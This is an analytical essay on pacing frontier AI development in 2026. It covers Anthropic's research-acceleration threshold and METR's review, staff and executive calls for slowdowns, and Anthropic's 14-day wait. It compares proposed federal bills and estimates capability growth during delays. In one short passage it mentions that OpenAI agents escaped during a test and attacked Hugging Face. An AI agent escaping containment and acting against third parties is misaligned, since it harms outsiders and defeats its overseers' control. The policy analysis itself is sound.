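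The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. A model crosses it if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version of the report, writing that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

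The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, so Anthropic's public wording suggested more precision than the estimate had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

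Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic could therefore accept that it had met the threshold without agreeing with METR's view of the present.

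Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic promised in its 2026 policy to delay only if it has no close rival or if every close rival is careful, and neither condition was clearly met in November. So far, the threshold has been more useful as a warning to others than as a restraint on Anthropic.

### From a staff letter to a fourteen-day wait

Employees called for tools to control the pace of AI development before their chief executives proposed slowing down. By late July, 1,224 people at frontier companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026)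 considered the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped attract so many signatures.

The signatories also said they had turned to the government because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. The race model describes this problem. That week, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

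In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown the same month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. The plan had three steps:

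1. Companies give outside evaluators access to their systems much like an employee's.
2. Democratic governments and the industry together govern the pace of development.
3. The United States seeks agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed to the first step and has begun working with such evaluators. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios later recalled in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, White found a more mixed reaction among policymakers. It was easy for the executives to support a slowdown in principle, because Amodei had not yet said how much slower development should be.

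*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines five principles for a federal law: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider powers to pace the frontier. One speed limit would require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

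Anthropic adopted a shorter version immediately. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic is also delaying pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026) notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which is weak evidence that investors did not consider the delay disastrous.

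The response from outside was less friendly, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes it as a "chilly reception". Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to suit itself.

Other critics thought that Amodei had offered far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, raised the 50 to 85 km/h. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a decisive level of capability. Six waits of 14 days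 would then add at most 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days at most 12 to 18 months.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, who had already given up on persuading the companies from inside, urged safety-minded staff to resign. Amodei holds nearly the opposite view, that a careful company at the frontier can lead the others to become more careful because they compete with it for staff. When candidates chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies then became more interested in the practice.

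If Amodei is right about that, resignations ought to put pressure on companies too, provided the people who leave say why. But resignations would also leave fewer people who could object to an unsafe test or report it, and the whistleblower protections in California's law depend on such people. Bengio's advice makes most sense for employees whose managers already ignore them.

### What the companies and Congress propose

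By June, both leading American developers had asked for some kind of federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, annotated a blueprint from that month that appears to be OpenAI's. The blueprint's central idea is a gate run by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, with private assessors examining the models.

Anthropic also set out a framework in June and turned it into a draft bill, which leaked in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft and quotes Anthropic confirming that it represents the June proposals.

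Three bills were before Congress or in preparation by early December. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, revised the FRONTIER Act, which she had first written with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

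| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| June blueprint, apparently OpenAI's | Private assessors | CAISI, through a gate before release | Liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption |
| Anthropic's October draft | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them | Government, for a foreseeable and imminent risk above set levels | Overrides some state laws |
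| Amodei's November outline | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Government could block risky training | Wait of perhaps 60–90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government | No binding federal safety standards; stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government, by refusing approval before release | No direct limit on pace; stronger state laws survive |
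| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Binding standards; possible limits on pace; liability; stronger state laws survive; most duties start after 18 months |

Anthropic's draft would make a model hard to block. The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These figures match California's definition of catastrophic risk, but requiring the risk to be imminent makes the test considerably stricter. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen but nobody tried for a year, the company could argue throughout that year that the risk was not imminent. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

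The government would face fewer obstacles under MONITOR, because developers would need approval for every advanced model they release. A statutory licence could improve on the improvised reviews of summer 2026 if it came with published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal. Without those, it would mainly write into law the uncertainty that developers already complain about.

SAFE goes further than the other proposals. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. California's and New York's laws leave internal deployment mostly to the developer. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

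The liability section would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which fits the attack on Hugging Face quite well. Testing before internal deployment would address the attack less well, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Evaluators inside the company would have had to check how OpenAI contained its tests as well as the results.

The proposals also differ on whether private or public bodies should do the testing. Supporters of private verifiers argue that government is too slow to keep up. In a press release for the original FRONTIER Act, carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes private verification, called for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The Institute for Security and Technology replies that because there are only about five frontier companies, government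 testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry.

The institute's argument is strong on speed but less certain on independence. CAISI's staff reportedly answered informally to a White House office in November, and the UK's public testers had a serious accident in July. Private evaluators are instead open to pressure from the companies if the companies choose and pay them. Anthropic's draft would forbid payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator with five possible customers has reason to stay on good terms with all of them. The institute also warns that a gate's strength is limited by CAISI's capacity to test every frontier release.

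None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The White House asked for nearly the reverse in March, and Hashim and colleagues call the change remarkable. In a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy wants to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Keeping stronger state laws in force would preserve Illinois's audits, but developers would have to follow federal and state rules at once.

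### How far AI moves during a delay

Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of software tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate doubled every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. Applying that rate to the periods in these proposals gives an estimate of how much capability would grow during each.

| Period | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait, 14 days | 0.13 | 9% |
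| Review under the June order, up to 30 days | 0.27 | 21% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, 6 weeks | 0.38 | 30% |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait, 60 days | 0.55 | 46% |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait, 90 days | 0.82 | 77% |
| Start of most SAFE duties, 18 months | 5 | 32 times as long |

A 32-fold increase would raise the present best of 27 hours to 864 hours, about five months of full-time work for one person. Under the older trend, which doubles every seven months, the figure would grow roughly sixfold in 18 months, to about 160 hours, or four working weeks. In either case, officials would be applying their first standards to models much more capable than those Congress had in mind when it passed the law.

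In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello. One provision of SAFE would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency orders halting a model. But the Secretary would need evidence to justify such an order, and the testing that would supply it would come later. Starting reporting and access requirements sooner, while allowing more time for detailed standards, would better fit the pace of the technology.

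The trend in task length does not measure danger, since a model can complete longer programming tasks without getting better at laboratory biology. It also covers only public models, so the companies' best unreleased models may be further along. The trend could slow down, or speed up if AI contributes more to research.

More important, development continues during a delay. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, its researchers can still use the previous model, so the company loses only the extra help the new one would have given. Suppose the new model would make research 50% faster. In 14 days with the old model, the researchers would do work that would take a little over nine days with the new one, so the wait would set them back less than five days. A 90-day wait would set them back 30 days.

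Waiting periods therefore do little to slow AI, but they may be a decent way to make it safer. A company knows least about a model just after training it, and using the model for research means letting it write code and launch experiments. Fourteen days is enough time for about one METR evaluation. Sixty to 90 days is enough for another trial like the one with novices, if the developer recruited the participants before the waiting period began.

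### Testing the objections

Many opponents worry that China would use any American delay to catch up. If the best open-weight models are about six months behind and each new model is delayed by the full 60 to 90 day wait, the lead would be gone after two or three generations. With the smaller losses in the example above, it would last six to nine generations. A strict cap on growth would use it up much sooner. But rivals that learn partly by copying American models would also have less to copy if the frontier moved more slowly.

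Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes keeping chips from China while negotiating with it on safety. In September the White House took steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would help in an emergency, but it falls far short of an agreed limit on the pace of development that each side could verify. For now, short delays look compatible with an American lead, but longer ones would probably need China's agreement.

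Sacks's charge of regulatory capture fits some of these proposals better than others. A licence can protect established companies, because they can afford the lawyers and already know the officials. Anthropic's draft has features that any developer would like, including a high bar for blocking models and limits on some state laws. A limit on the pace of frontier development, by contrast, would hurt the leading company most, because everyone behind it could keep catching up. Anthropic would be unlikely to choose such a limit to protect its position, though it might accept one if its closest rival also had to slow down.

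Limits on pace would also be hard to verify. METR had more access to Anthropic than any earlier outside group, and its estimates of the pace of progress still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the historical rate, depending on the method. If CAISI had capped progress at 1.5 times that rate, Anthropic would have complied under some analyses and broken the rule under others. Limiting computing power would be easier, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so a cap on training compute alone could miss it.

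A waiting period is simpler to check, because an evaluator inside the company can look at which model ran which job, but it still needs careful definitions. Anthropic's 14 days begin after training, and the wording does not clearly rule out using an unfinished version of the model during training. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as capabilities research, since the same code can make a model both safer and more useful. Lorica raises the related problem of how regulators should define AI-driven self-improvement.

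METR's assessment is encouraging in that fewer than three full-time people learned a great deal in eleven weeks. They could not finish checking how Anthropic divided its computing power because Anthropic withdrew the check, and no law gave them a right to continue. SAFE would give government evaluators the same role with legal backing.

Slower progress would also harm people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay would do harm. The waiting periods would restrict how a company uses a new model in its own research, but patients and doctors could still use it. The harm would come from delays to later models, which would be days or weeks under the short waits and perhaps years under a strict cap. The case for short waits is therefore strong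 even for someone who is very hopeful about AI, but justifying a strict cap requires much more confidence that the extra time would prevent a catastrophe.

### What voters want

In polls, the public favours slowing AI development. AP-NORC titled its October 2026 poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and Hashim and colleagues report a Transformer poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown. These results suggest that a politician could endorse pacing without losing public support. They offer little evidence on whether voters would prefer a 14-day wait or a cap lasting years, or how they would feel if a slowdown delayed a new drug.

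In Transformer's series on the 2028 election, Trahan argues that Democrats can't wait until then to provide the safeguards voters want, while Representative Nathaniel Moran wants Republicans to offer safeguards that still let the country move fast. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need either the signature of a president who opposes federal legislation or enough Republican votes to override a veto. In early December, SAFE had one Republican sponsor, and Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.
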